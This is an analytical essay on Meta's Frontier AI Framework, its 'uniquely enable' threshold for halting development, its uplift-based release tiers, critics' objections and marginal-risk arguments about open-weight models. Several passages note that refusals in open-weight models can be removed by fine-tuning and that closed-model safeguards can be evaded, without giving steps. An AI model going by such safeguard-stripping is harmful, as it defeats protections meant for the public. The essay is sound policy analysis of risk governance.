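# Meta's "uniquely enable" rule and whether an open-weight AI model could ever trip it

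## What Meta's rule said and which decisions it governed

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published on 3 February 2025, set rules for how the company builds and releases its most advanced AI models. Meta committed to stop developing any model that would "uniquely enable" one of a short list of ways to cause a catastrophe, if it could find no way to reduce the danger. It defined the phrase narrowly, to cover only catastrophes that could not be caused in that way without that particular model. Critics replied that no model would meet this standard if it gave only partial help or if similar models existed elsewhere. In April 2026 a successor document, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, made "substantially contribute" the main standard instead.

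### Open weights and safety frameworks

A language model is, for practical purposes, a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that its developer arrives at through training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the weights of their best models to themselves and sell access. Meta set out to be different, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), and launched its open-weight Llama family in February 2023. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most are only partly open because they come without the training data and training pipeline.

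A company that keeps its model's weights private can still publish them later, but once it does, it cannot get the copies back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that if a closed model turns out to be hazardous, its developer can patch or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model can release a corrected version, but this helps only if people running the old one choose to switch, and the developer cannot see what they are doing with it. Safeguards are also weaker, because anyone who has the weights can switch off an external filter and remove the model's trained refusals by fine-tuning it (training it further). People have already fine-tuned versions of thousands of open-weight text models to remove their refusals.

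The largest models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Open weights also have benefits. Outsiders can audit the model, researchers can look inside it, and a hospital or a bank can run it without sending data to anyone. But a developer has to weigh the risks and benefits before release, because it has few ways to control the model afterwards.

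A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for what it will do if a model shows dangerous capabilities. The first appeared in September 2023. By the end of 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and had proposed such frameworks. Much of the growth came from a summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies, including Meta, signed a set of voluntary promises on 21 May 2024. The UK government announced the promises the same day in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

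The text they signed, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), committed each company to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless mitigated, and to explain how it had chosen them. In the extreme case the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They could base a threshold on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model, but they agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a model had crossed it. The commitments did not require a test of uniqueness. Meta, which already had a strong commitment to open release, chose that test itself. Its announcement of the framework, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), presented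 the framework as an account of how risk enters the company's release decisions, and called open sourcing AI "not optional" for American leadership in technology.

### From a catastrophic outcome to a decision

Meta (2025) started from the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, whereas some developers set a threshold at a particular capability, such as expert knowledge of virology. Meta argued that capability thresholds overstate the danger, since a model can have a capability without anybody being able to do harm with it. To qualify, an outcome had to meet four criteria. It had to be plausible, with a causal path that testers could simulate at least in part, and catastrophic in scale. It had to be "net new", meaning that nobody could already bring it about with existing tools and resources. Its effects also had to be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

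Six outcomes passed, three in cybersecurity and three in chemical and biological weapons. For each, Meta described one or more threat scenarios, or ways someone could use a model to bring the outcome about, eight in all. One cyber scenario is the fully automated compromise of an up-to-date, well-defended company network, from first entry to ransom or the theft of trade secrets, at far below the black-market price or in a short time. In one biological scenario, small cells of people with low or moderate skill acquire enough scientific and operational ability to succeed at complex laboratory work.

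Each scenario depends on enabling capabilities, which are the abilities a model must have for the scenario to work. For the small cells, Meta's examples were graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, doctoral-level proficiency in the relevant speciality, and the ability to summarise technical material so that a non-expert can follow it. Meta gave only examples and withheld the detailed steps while it considered how much it could safely publish.

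Testing then ran in two rounds. The first used an early checkpoint, a saved state of the model partway through training, mainly to rule out danger. If the model fell short on the enabling capabilities, training and monitoring continued. If it had all of them at a sufficient level, a second round tested whether the model would actually enable the scenario. Meta said that in both rounds it would prepare the model as an attacker might, using the tools available at the time, and would account for how it planned to release the model. It could also consider what an attacker would still lack, such as money, restricted materials or a laboratory.

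Meta set no fixed numbers for "sufficient" performance on the enabling capabilities or for "significant" uplift, which is the improvement a model gives a person or group at a task compared with doing it without that model. In two footnotes, Meta stated that the science of evaluation could not yet supply such numbers. Instead, experts would deliberate on the evidence, and senior decision-makers would approve the final assessment of uplift. The companies at Seoul had agreed that outsiders or insiders should be able to assess a breach, but at Meta the company's own managers would make that judgement, with outside experts involved "where appropriate".

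The judgement placed the model in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stop development; only a small number of experts keep access |
| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable any | Do not release; only a core research team has access while Meta tries to bring the risk down to moderate |
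| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Release, with security and mitigations that depend on the type of release |

A leadership team made the final decision. It could approve the release, ask for more tests or demand further mitigations. Below the critical tier, it would also weigh the model's expected benefits.

The word "uniquely" therefore governed one decision, whether to go on developing a model. A different test, one tier lower, governed release, and a model could fail it without being unique. METR, quoting pages 12 and 13 of Meta's document, lists the high tier under its heading for halting deployment and only the critical tier under its heading for halting development. Much other commentary conflates the two tests. The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, asks in its critique *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* what "uniquely" means if a second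 model could do the same thing. It concludes that it is unclear whether models would meet Meta's "risk thresholds", as though all of them depended on that word. Meta is partly responsible for the confusion, because its introduction first defines "our thresholds", in the plural, by how far a model would uniquely enable a scenario, and two sentences later defines the high and moderate ones by uplift. The table of tiers, which assigns the consequences, is more precise.

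Neither prohibition was final. A threat scenario covered only what Meta called an essential part of the path to catastrophe, so if a model seemed to uniquely enable one, Meta would first pause development. During the pause, it would try to mitigate the risk and look for other barriers further along the path. If it found one, it would add a new threat scenario based on that barrier to the framework and test the model again, and the model could then drop to the high tier. Development would stay frozen only if Meta found no other barrier and no mitigation worked.

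A model in the high tier could also move down if mitigations reduced its risk to moderate. Meta's examples of mitigations included fine-tuning, misuse filtering, sanctions screening, geographic blocking and a staged release. Most of these work well only while the developer runs the model itself. Someone with a copy of the weights can leave out the filter, train away the refusals and send the copy to any country. If Meta tested its mitigations against the planned form of release, as it said it would, an open-weight model had fewer ways out of the high tier than the same model offered as a service.

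### "Would not occur without this particular model"

The appendix to Meta's 2025 framework defines a "uniquely enabling" model as one that is "an essential controlling factor in a given outcome". Under the same definition, a model meets the critical threshold if Meta determines that "a specified threat scenario would not occur without this particular model".

The second sentence is a counterfactual test of whether the scenario would still happen if this model were missing and everything else stayed the same. If it would, the model does not uniquely enable the scenario.

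Which alternatives to Meta's model count depends on how the scenario is worded. A government laboratory that could do the small cells' work unaided does not count, because that scenario concerns people of low or moderate skill. A team of expensive human hackers does not count in the network intrusion scenario if it specifies a price they could not match. But if the cell could download another developer's AI model and get equally far, the scenario would occur anyway, so Meta's model would not be critical under the plain wording of the definition. The test does not require the model to do everything. A cell also needs equipment and materials, but the model can be indispensable alongside them.

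So a model can fail to uniquely enable a scenario either because it can't enable it or because another model can too. Meta wrote that a model that does not uniquely enable the scenario cannot lead to the catastrophe, "because this essential part is still a barrier". That reasoning holds only in the first case, when the model is too weak. If a rival model has already removed the barrier, both models can lead to the catastrophe.

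Some invented figures make the difference between uniqueness and uplift easier to see. Suppose a cell attempting the laboratory work would succeed 2 times in 100 with books and the internet alone, 30 times in 100 if it also had the AI models already available, and 35 times in 100 with Meta's new model on top. Write *p*₁ for the chance of success with the new model and *p*₀ for the chance without it. Then

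uplift = *p*₁ − *p*₀

and everything turns on what the cell has in the "without" case. That is the baseline, the state of the world with which one compares a model's effect. Against a baseline with no AI, the new model and its predecessors together account for 33 points. Against a baseline that includes existing models, the new one adds 5. Marginal risk is the same idea applied to danger instead of skill: the risk a model adds beyond a chosen baseline. In Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body to which Meta belongs, the term refers more specifically to what a model adds to everything already possible at the time, in contrast to a standard that stays fixed at some past date.

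Uniqueness is a much stricter condition than uplift. Taken literally, it requires *p*₀ to be zero. A model that raised the cell's chances from 30% to 90% would provide large uplift but still fail the condition, because the scenario would sometimes occur without it.

Such a model also fits none of the tiers as the table defines them, because it is sufficient for a catastrophe but not the only model that is. It isn't critical, because it isn't unique. It isn't high, because that tier is for models that give significant uplift but do "not enable execution of any threat scenario", and this one does enable one. It clearly isn't moderate either. Presumably Meta would have called it high and kept it in-house, since elsewhere in the document the company promised without qualification not to release a model with significant uplift.

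### Other comparisons with what already exists

The uniqueness test was the most visible comparison with existing technology in Meta's 2025 framework. Meta also made several such comparisons earlier in the process, one of which is directly relevant to release decisions.

The "net new" criterion came first and determined which harms the framework covered. An outcome counted only if the kind of attacker described could not currently achieve it, at the scale and cost described, using "existing tools and resources". Meta did not say whether those tools included AI, but the Frontier Model Forum took them to include other frontier models. On that reading, an outcome would no longer be new once any developer's model had made it achievable. Meta could then drop it from the list, because it had reserved the right to remove outcomes that no longer met its criteria.

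When planning a model, Meta would pick a reference class of comparable models, both its own and other developers', and use it throughout training to guide its expectations, tests and mitigations. If a model looked likely to go well beyond the current frontier, Meta would run a threat-modelling exercise in advance. The reference class also helped Meta decide which models needed closer study, including the uplift studies that separated the high tier from the moderate tier, but it did not by itself place a model in a tier.

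Even the definition of a frontier model was comparative. The opening section of the 2025 framework said it applied to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, the same words the companies had used at Seoul. The definition in the appendix covered only models that "exceed" them. Under the appendix wording, a model that only matched the best already available was outside the framework, whatever it could do.

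For open weights, the most important comparison is in the uplift study, an experiment in which one group attempts a task with the new model and a control group attempts it without. Meta's control group had access to existing resources, and the appendix lists "textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models" as examples. With the invented figures above, the uplift in such a study would be 5 points, not 33. A model did not have to be unique for Meta to bar its release, but where Meta relied on such a study, the model did have to be noticeably better than what people already had. The definition does not specify which existing models the control group should get, or whether they include versions whose safeguards someone has already removed.

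## The case that the threshold could not be reached

The word "uniquely" drew criticism within days. On 6 February 2025 the Center for AI Policy wrote that Meta had used "subtle language" to narrow its thresholds. It asked whether a model that could design a bioweapon would still meet the threshold if a second AI model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same. It also objected that a model needed all of the enabling capabilities to meet a threshold, so a model that helped with only one important step would not qualify. It added that nothing in the US obliged Meta to keep its promises, and called for binding, independent safety evaluations.

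The answer to the question about human experts depends on the scenario. They make no difference in the scenario involving small, unskilled cells. In another scenario, a well-resourced and highly skilled group obtains a high-impact biological agent and scales up production. If such a group could do that unaided, no AI model could uniquely enable the scenario. Meta could reply that its "net new" criterion is meant to exclude outcomes that people can already bring about. In a third scenario, a group with extensive resources speeds up its work on a novel agent, and experts working at their usual pace are no substitute for the model.

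The Center for AI Policy also gave Meta some credit. It called Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release "a refreshing concession", commended the company for keeping the promise it made at Seoul, and noted that it had considered both state and non-state attackers.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer made a broader attack in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI. They praised Meta for setting out explicit conditions for a halt but objected to the qualifiers, which limit the halt to scenarios that Meta has identified and can simulate. They argued that failing to find a path to catastrophe is some evidence that none exists, but that Meta treats this failure as a reason to leave the danger out altogether.

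Reviewers who scored Meta's framework disagreed about how much the wording mattered. In *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (July 2025), part of its index of AI companies, the non-profit Future of Life Institute gave Meta 90% for its policy of halting development when safeguards fall short. Anthropic came next with 50%, and Google DeepMind and xAI got 10% each. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies for SaferAI, another non-profit, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. On nearly the same criterion they gave Meta 50%, still the joint highest score. They accepted that Meta had clearly committed to stopping, but objected that "uniquely enable" measures risk against existing capabilities instead of measuring absolute harm. They also called the commitment and the process behind it "highly commendable" and unmatched by any other company.

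The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes several emerging ways to set a threshold, including testing whether a model could uniquely enable a scenario, and does not object to that approach.

### A model that enables a scenario without being unique

Under a literal reading of the table of tiers, neither the ban on further development nor the ban on release applies to a model that enables a threat scenario but does not uniquely enable it. Meta almost certainly did not intend this, and there are two ways to fix the wording.

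One way to read the tiers is to ignore the high tier's upper limit, which excludes any model that enables a scenario. This fits Meta's unqualified promise not to release a model with significant uplift. The Future of Life Institute read the tiers this way in its November 2025 edition, describing a high-tier model as one that "can not yet uniquely enable" a scenario but gives significant uplift. On this reading, Meta may continue to develop the model but cannot release it.

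The other repair is to disregard the word "uniquely". In its section on testing, Meta said the second round tested whether a model "would enable execution of the threat scenario", and then explained how a model that passed could move to the high tier if other barriers remained. Such a model would presumably have started in the critical tier, so this passage seems to treat enabling a scenario as enough for that tier, whether or not another model can do the same. But a few pages earlier, Meta said the same test was for whether the model "could uniquely enable" the scenario.

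The first repair fits the document better, because Meta defined the term only in the appendix, and that definition depends on what would happen without "this particular model". Meta also closed the gap this way in 2026, when it removed the upper limit from the high tier. So the gap looks like careless drafting rather than a way to release dangerous weights. Under this repair, though, the critics are right about development, because a model could be good enough to enable a catastrophe and still not trigger the order to stop.

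One could also argue the reverse, that almost every high-tier model belongs in the critical tier, because whether an outcome is "net new" depends partly on its cost. Suppose that breaking into a well-defended company costs $1 million on the black market, and a new model cuts the price to $900,000. An attacker with $950,000 can now afford the break-in and couldn't before, so the model has uniquely enabled it for that attacker. If any saving counts, Meta would have to stop development far more often than its critics expect.

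Meta's best answer is that it wrote the scenarios before testing and did not tailor them to each attacker's budget. The intrusion has to cost "significantly less" than it does on the black market, or take a short time. A saving of 95% probably meets the cost test and a saving of 10% probably doesn't, so a model could help an attacker without enabling the scenario. But Meta never said how much less counts as significant, so its managers have to decide where the high tier ends as well as whether a given model has gone past it.

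### Ways out of the critical tier

In the framework's table of risk tiers, a model that meets the "uniquely enable" rule is critical only if Meta also cannot mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context". Elsewhere in the framework, Meta assigned the critical tier on uniqueness alone and treated mitigation as a separate condition. Under either version, development stops only if the model meets the rule and Meta cannot mitigate the risk.

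Since Meta proposes the deployment, it can change the proposal. Suppose it plans to publish the weights of a model that uniquely enables a scenario, then finds that no safeguard would still work after publication. It could instead put the model behind filters in its own products or restrict it to its own staff, both of which Meta's definition of release includes. If the safeguards worked in either setting, development could continue. Meta could also satisfy the condition with safeguards so strict that the model lost much of its usefulness.

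Meta could fairly reply that a developer with a safe way to use a model has no reason to abandon it. The change of plan would also keep the weights private, which is what critics of open release want in such a case. But the standard that the mitigations have to meet is vague. Meta promised to reduce the risk to "moderate levels", and Stelling and colleagues scored its description of the safeguards needed in deployment at only 10% because Meta did not define what counts as moderate. The moderate tier is for models without significant uplift, and Meta does not quantify "significant". An outsider would therefore struggle to tell whether a mitigation had worked well enough to justify carrying on.

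A model can also drop to the high tier if Meta finds another barrier further along the path to catastrophe. There will often be one, because each scenario covers only one part of a long path. For example, a group that has mastered the laboratory work may still be unable to obtain restricted materials. Meta set no limit on how many times it could repeat this process.

A model that moves down to the high tier by this route can still do what it did in the first test. Under Meta's table, however, a high-tier model must not enable any scenario that Meta has identified as potentially sufficient for catastrophe. The model can therefore qualify for the high tier only if Meta, having found a new barrier, relaxes the test the model has just met by no longer regarding the first scenario as sufficient.

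There is a reasonable case for allowing this. If the remaining barrier holds, nobody can complete the path, and a permanent stop would be premature. Meta would pause development while it investigated, and it still could not release the model once it reached the high tier. Meta would also have to update its framework, so a careful reader might notice the new scenario even though the company withholds the details.

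However, barriers can fall. Someone who cannot obtain a material today may find a supplier next year, or a later AI tool may make the material unnecessary. Meta committed to monitoring changes in the world around its models, but wrote only that it "may choose to reevaluate certain models" after revising the framework. It could act on what it learned if the model were still on its own servers. But if mitigations had already brought the model down to moderate risk and Meta had published the weights, it could not withdraw them after a new evaluation.

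### Models that only match the frontier

Meta's definition of a frontier model is also inconsistent, with "match or exceed" in the opening section and "exceed" in the appendix. If the appendix prevails, neither the critical tier nor the high tier applies to a model that only equals a dangerous rival model.

In Meta's favour, the opening section sets the scope and refers directly to the Seoul commitments. Meta introduced the appendix as a set of definitions "to aid understanding" and warned that they might change, so on an ordinary reading the opening section should prevail. But when Meta listed its revisions in 2026, it quoted the narrower wording as the definition it was replacing. A model now counts as frontier if, among other possibilities, it is likely to be at least as advanced as one that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or if its training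 took at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The computing condition does not depend on what other developers have built.

The inconsistency matters more for the decision to release a model than for the decision to stop development. A model that only matches an existing one will rarely be unique, so the critical tier would usually not apply to it under either wording. The exception is a model that equals its rivals overall but is ahead of them in biology or hacking. The high tier, which governs release, does not require uniqueness. A model that equals the best existing model could still give significant uplift over the resources in Meta's control group, for instance if the rival it equals is not available to the public. Meta would have to keep such a model in-house under "match or exceed", but the framework would not address it under "exceed".

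### Three meanings of "unreachable"

Calling Meta's critical threshold unreachable could mean that no possible model could meet it, that no real model is likely to, or that a model would meet it only once the danger had arrived. These claims need different evidence, and Meta can answer some better than others.

The claim that no possible model could meet the threshold is wrong on the natural reading of the rule. For example, Meta could train a model that lets a small, unskilled cell succeed at the laboratory work when no existing tool or model does. If Meta planned to publish the weights, found no mitigation that would survive publication or any safer way to deploy the model, and could identify no other barrier, the model would be critical. The "net new" criterion even helps such a model meet the threshold, since it selects outcomes that nobody can yet bring about, and the first model to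 make one possible has no existing substitute.

The claim comes close to being true if future models count as alternatives, because almost nothing would then be unique. Meta put no time limit on "would not occur without this particular model". If a competitor is likely to build an equally capable model six months later, the scenario would occur without Meta's model, only later. Meta probably meant the alternatives available at the time of the test, since it asked whether an outcome could "currently" be realised, but it did not include that word in its definition of uniqueness.

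It is harder to say whether a real model is likely to meet the threshold. Meta must have thought of the scenario in advance and be able to simulate it. The model has to pass both rounds of tests and have no equivalent elsewhere, every mitigation has to fail, and there must be no further barrier. A company that trails its competitors will seldom be the first to reach a dangerous capability, so it could build models for years without meeting the uniqueness requirement.

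Proving uniqueness is also difficult. Suppose that 30 people attempt a task without the model and all of them fail. At the usual 95% level of confidence, their true chance of success could still be as high as 9.5%, because

(1 − 0.095)³⁰ ≈ 0.05

An experiment of this size can show that a model makes a large difference, but not that the scenario would never occur without it. Meta left the decision to experts and senior managers, who could call a model critical without statistical proof. But Meta did not say how sure they had to be, and a company that has spent heavily on a model has an obvious reason to ask for more certainty before giving it up.

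The complaint best supported by the framework is that the threshold comes too late. Meta tests a model after at least some of its training, so a capability can exist before anyone finds it. The model then stays in the critical tier only if Meta can see nothing left that would prevent the catastrophe. Stelling and colleagues recommend building a safety margin into thresholds because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly, but the critical tier has none. By that stage the weights are on Meta's servers, where someone might steal them, and Meta promised to guard them only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", a qualification it did not attach to the high tier.

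Meta would refuse to release a model that gave significant uplift, even if it was far from able to enable a scenario by itself. This gives decisions about publishing weights much of the margin that the critical tier lacks, as long as Meta measures uplift against a sensible baseline. Development has less protection, because Meta could end its pause as soon as it found another barrier or a mitigation it judged adequate.

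## The case for judging a model by what it adds

Meta first defends its rule by pointing out that the same AI capability can serve good and bad ends. A model with doctoral-level knowledge of biology can help a hospital laboratory or a weapons maker, sometimes with the same answer. A developer that stops as soon as a model has this knowledge also gives up the medical use. Meta objected to capability thresholds partly because it did not want to hold back models that pose no catastrophic risk and could do a great deal of good.

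Meta also pointed out that the path to a catastrophe is usually long and that much of it lies outside the model. Suppose the path has *n* steps, and write *q* for an attacker's chance of getting through each step after reaching it. The chance of completing the whole path is

*P* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

If any one of these chances is zero, *P* is zero too, however much the model helps with the other steps. So Meta is right that a blocked essential step blocks the outcome, but only when nobody can get past that step. If the step is hard but possible, help with the others still makes a catastrophe more likely.

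Meta chose thresholds based on outcomes partly for practical reasons. Capabilities change as the technology develops, but the outcomes worth preventing stay much the same, so these thresholds should need less rewriting. They also let testers concentrate on the most urgent dangers. Meta wanted to consider benefits too, though it admitted that it could not measure them well, since it is hard to put a value on a scientific advance and benefits and harms can emerge on different timescales. It argued that considering benefits would lead it to safeguards that reduce serious risks without destroying the model's value.

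A developer could trace the path to harm and count the benefits of its own model without comparing it with others. The case for comparing models comes mainly from the debate over open weights, where researchers had set out a method for assessing marginal risk a year earlier.

### Six steps for finding what a model adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked how much open-weight models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. The 25 authors came from universities, companies and non-profits, and one of them worked at Meta. They adapted their method from threat modelling in computer security. It has six steps:

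1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens, or could happen, without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given the existing harms and defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, including by using AI themselves.
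6. State the uncertainties and assumptions behind the answer.

The risk a model adds depends partly on existing defences. A model that writes very persuasive phishing emails adds little risk if mail filters catch them as reliably as they catch those written by people.

Kapoor and colleagues then used the six steps to assess seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and judged six incomplete. For example, a 2023 study of whether open weights would give untrained people access to pandemic pathogens did not compare the model's help with information already on the internet. It also did not consider controls on buying raw materials, or whether people could get the same help from closed models by evading their safeguards.

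According to the paper, an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it does not by itself show that open-weight models increase the risk. Such a study does not rule out an increase either. The paper also included studies that were not designed to compare open-weight models with anything else, which partly explains the low scores.

The one complete study examined computer-generated images of child sexual abuse and found added harm. Most of the images came from versions of Stable Diffusion, an image model with public weights, and users had disabled its watermarking.

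Kapoor and colleagues also made a preliminary assessment of two kinds of misuse. They judged that open-weight models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws. They knew of no malicious users who had succeeded with an open-weight model, attackers already had other tools for this, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. They found considerable added risk for altered sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but a fine-tuned open-weight model let people without expertise make them of a specific person, often on an ordinary laptop. People had already suffered harm, and good defences were hard to find.

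These contrasting results support the method, because a test that cleared every open-weight model would be useless. But the finding on software flaws describes the models of early 2024. It rests on the assumptions that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defence.

The paper acknowledged that its method could not settle whether to release a model, because it had no way to weigh added benefits against added risks. The method also could not account for dangers nobody had thought of.

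### Marginal risk in government policy

The US government took up the approach a few months later. President Biden had ordered a study of open-weight models, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, published its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* on 30 July 2024. The report's *Background* chapter counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater for powerful models with open weights than for similar models with closed weights, and greater than the risk from other technology, including search engines and smaller AI models. The risk must also come from future releases and add to the risk from weights that are already public.

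NTIA wanted to avoid regulating open-weight models more strictly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. But it warned that this "does not mean that it is wise to distribute an unsafe open model" just because equally unsafe systems already exist. In its view, governments should manage the risks of both open and closed models.

In the report's *Recommendations* chapter, NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights at that time or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to monitor the risks and consider acting if the marginal risks came to "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. It said restrictions on access should require significant evidence.

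NTIA recognised that this approach has a timing problem. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so proof that a release is dangerous may come only after the release, when it may be impossible to withdraw the capability. NTIA's answer was to test the best closed models. As long as those models stay ahead, testing them gives governments some warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. The warning is less useful when an open-weight developer reaches a capability first.

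Most commenters on NTIA's plans, including Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla, supported a marginal-risk analysis. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that many AI developers now use this approach but choose different baselines, and that total risk can grow unnoticed if the baseline keeps rising.

Marginal risk is usually easier to measure than total risk, as GovAI, a research institute, notes in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. Estimating the total risk of a biological attack requires knowing how many people want to carry one out and how good the world's defences are. An uplift study can measure how much a model helps with a task without knowing either.

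*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends marginal thresholds for most dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, as opposed to dangers that AI creates. It adds that developers should express the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would be far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

### The substitution argument

Marginal risk has its most direct bearing on open weights when a similar model is already public. The argument for release then runs as follows:

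1. Anyone can already download a model that is at least as useful for the threat scenario as the new one.
2. If the developer withholds the new model, everyone who would have misused it will use the existing one instead, with the same chance of success.
3. Withholding the new model therefore prevents no harm.
4. Releasing it would bring benefits that the existing model does not.
5. The developer should therefore release it.

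The argument is valid, provided release has no other downsides. A version of it applies between countries. NTIA warned in its *Policy Approaches* chapter that if other countries capable of building such models do not restrict their weights, "the risks will persist regardless of U.S. policy". The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 technical report on risk taxonomy and thresholds suggests that safety frameworks are most useful where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

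To count as a substitute, an existing model has to be freely available as well as equally capable. A closed model is a poor substitute if its developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that those controls work, because users can get around the safeguards of closed models too. So the comparison has to be with what people can actually do with the closed model.

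The two models also have to cost about the same to run. Suppose that an attacker has a 30% chance of success with either one, but that the existing model needs a rack of expensive chips while the new one runs on a desktop computer. If 10 groups can afford the first and 20 can afford the second, the expected number of successes doubles:

10 × 0.30 = 3  but  20 × 0.30 = 6

These figures are invented, but they show how a release can add danger even when it gives no extra help to anyone who could already run the older model. A new model can also add danger if it is easier to use, or if an attacker can strip its safeguards in an afternoon but would need weeks of skilled work to strip the older model's.

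A freely available model may not stay that way. NTIA noted that people are more likely to run large or heavily used models in commercial data centres, where legal takedown demands have more effect. If governments or hosting companies might restrict use of the existing model, releasing a second one would make that harder.

The argument also assumes that one release has no effect on the next, which is doubtful when developers watch each other. GovAI found that some companies' frameworks let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Stelling and colleagues report such a provision at Google DeepMind. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A release that adds no risk when it comes out could still help a competitor justify a later one.

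NTIA was right to apply its three conditions to benefits as well as risks. If the public already has an equally good model, it already has most of the benefits. A new model has to be better in some way that helps ordinary users without helping attackers, such as handling a neglected language well or coming with better documentation. Lower running costs don't meet that requirement because they help both groups.

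The substitution argument is therefore strong when the new model is nearly a copy of one that is cheap, easy to run and already widely downloaded, though such a release also matters less. The argument is much weaker when the two models only score similarly on a test of dangerous knowledge.

### The argument from openness

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has long argued more broadly for open weights. Fortune (2025) quotes a 2024 blog post in which he called open source necessary for a positive future with AI, partly because it would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. On a podcast that year, he also said a significant change in capabilities might make it unsafe to release a model openly.

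He returned to the subject on 10 August 2026 in an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. Most of it is about "superintelligence", by which he means AI beyond human ability, and who should control it. He wrote that if only one person had a superintelligent hacking tool, that person could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and repair weaknesses, making systems safer than they are today. He thought the most dangerous course was for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

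Zuckerberg expected defenders to do better than attackers because they would have more computing power and so could get more out of the same models. He cited Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which had recently relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the open-weight developer Z.AI, similarly argue that defenders can adapt an open-weight model and run it on their own machines during an attack, without depending on a few closed providers.

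He also argued that widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people look for its flaws and users can easily upgrade. Outside scrutiny helps with AI models too. Meta said in 2025 that open release lets others check its assessment of what a model can do, and Tse and colleagues add that testers can attack the model with the same tools a real adversary would use. But the comparison with software is limited, because someone who wants to misuse a model can keep the old version.

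The case is weakest for biological weapons, where a single success could be catastrophic and a better-equipped defender may have no chance to respond in time. Zuckerberg admitted that there was little history to judge from. He said people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious trouble, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cyberattacks. He favoured controls on physical materials and faster development of cures, and said Meta should change its strategy if harmful examples began to appear. That plan could work for closed models, but with open weights a change of strategy would affect only later releases.

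The technology newsletter Platformer objected to the essay's whole approach, arguing that Zuckerberg had recast AI safety as a question of who holds power when the more pressing question was whether people could control the systems at all.

Unlike the substitution argument, which depends on a release making no difference to attackers, Zuckerberg's argument could justify publishing a model that gives them significant new help, as long as defenders gain more. Meta ruled this out in its 2025 framework, promising to withhold any model with significant uplift, whatever its benefits.

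Meta has not treated the argument as a reason to publish everything either. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reports that, the day the essay came out, Meta released Muse Glimmer under an open-source licence. Muse Glimmer is a small model that can run on a personal computer. Zuckerberg promised only "some" further open releases, and said Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them.

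### Support for the uniqueness test

Most of these arguments support comparing a model with what already exists, but they do not show that a model must be indispensable before its developer acts. One can therefore accept the case for judging models by marginal risk and still reject the word "uniquely" in Meta's rule. If a model greatly raised an attacker's chance of success, Kapoor and colleagues' method would identify a large marginal risk, and NTIA's approach could justify restrictions, even if attackers sometimes succeeded without the model.

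Meta had used "uniquely" in a milder sense in its 2024 comments to NTIA. It recommended marginal-risk analysis, which compares open models with closed models and earlier technology, as a way to identify "risks uniquely presented by open foundation models". Those comments were about open models as a class. The 2025 test was much harder to meet because it applied to one model at a time.

The stricter test is easiest to defend as a rule for stopping development, which is the only decision it governed. A developer loses more by stopping than by withholding the weights, because it also gives up safer uses of the model and whatever it might learn from further work. If an equally dangerous model is already public, ending work on one that stays on Meta's servers may prevent very little harm. A separate, looser test can govern release, as Meta's did. This is a reasonable argument for a high bar, though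 it depends on nobody stealing the weights and on Meta keeping to its release rule. It also does not justify setting the bar at uniqueness instead of, say, a very large increase in risk.

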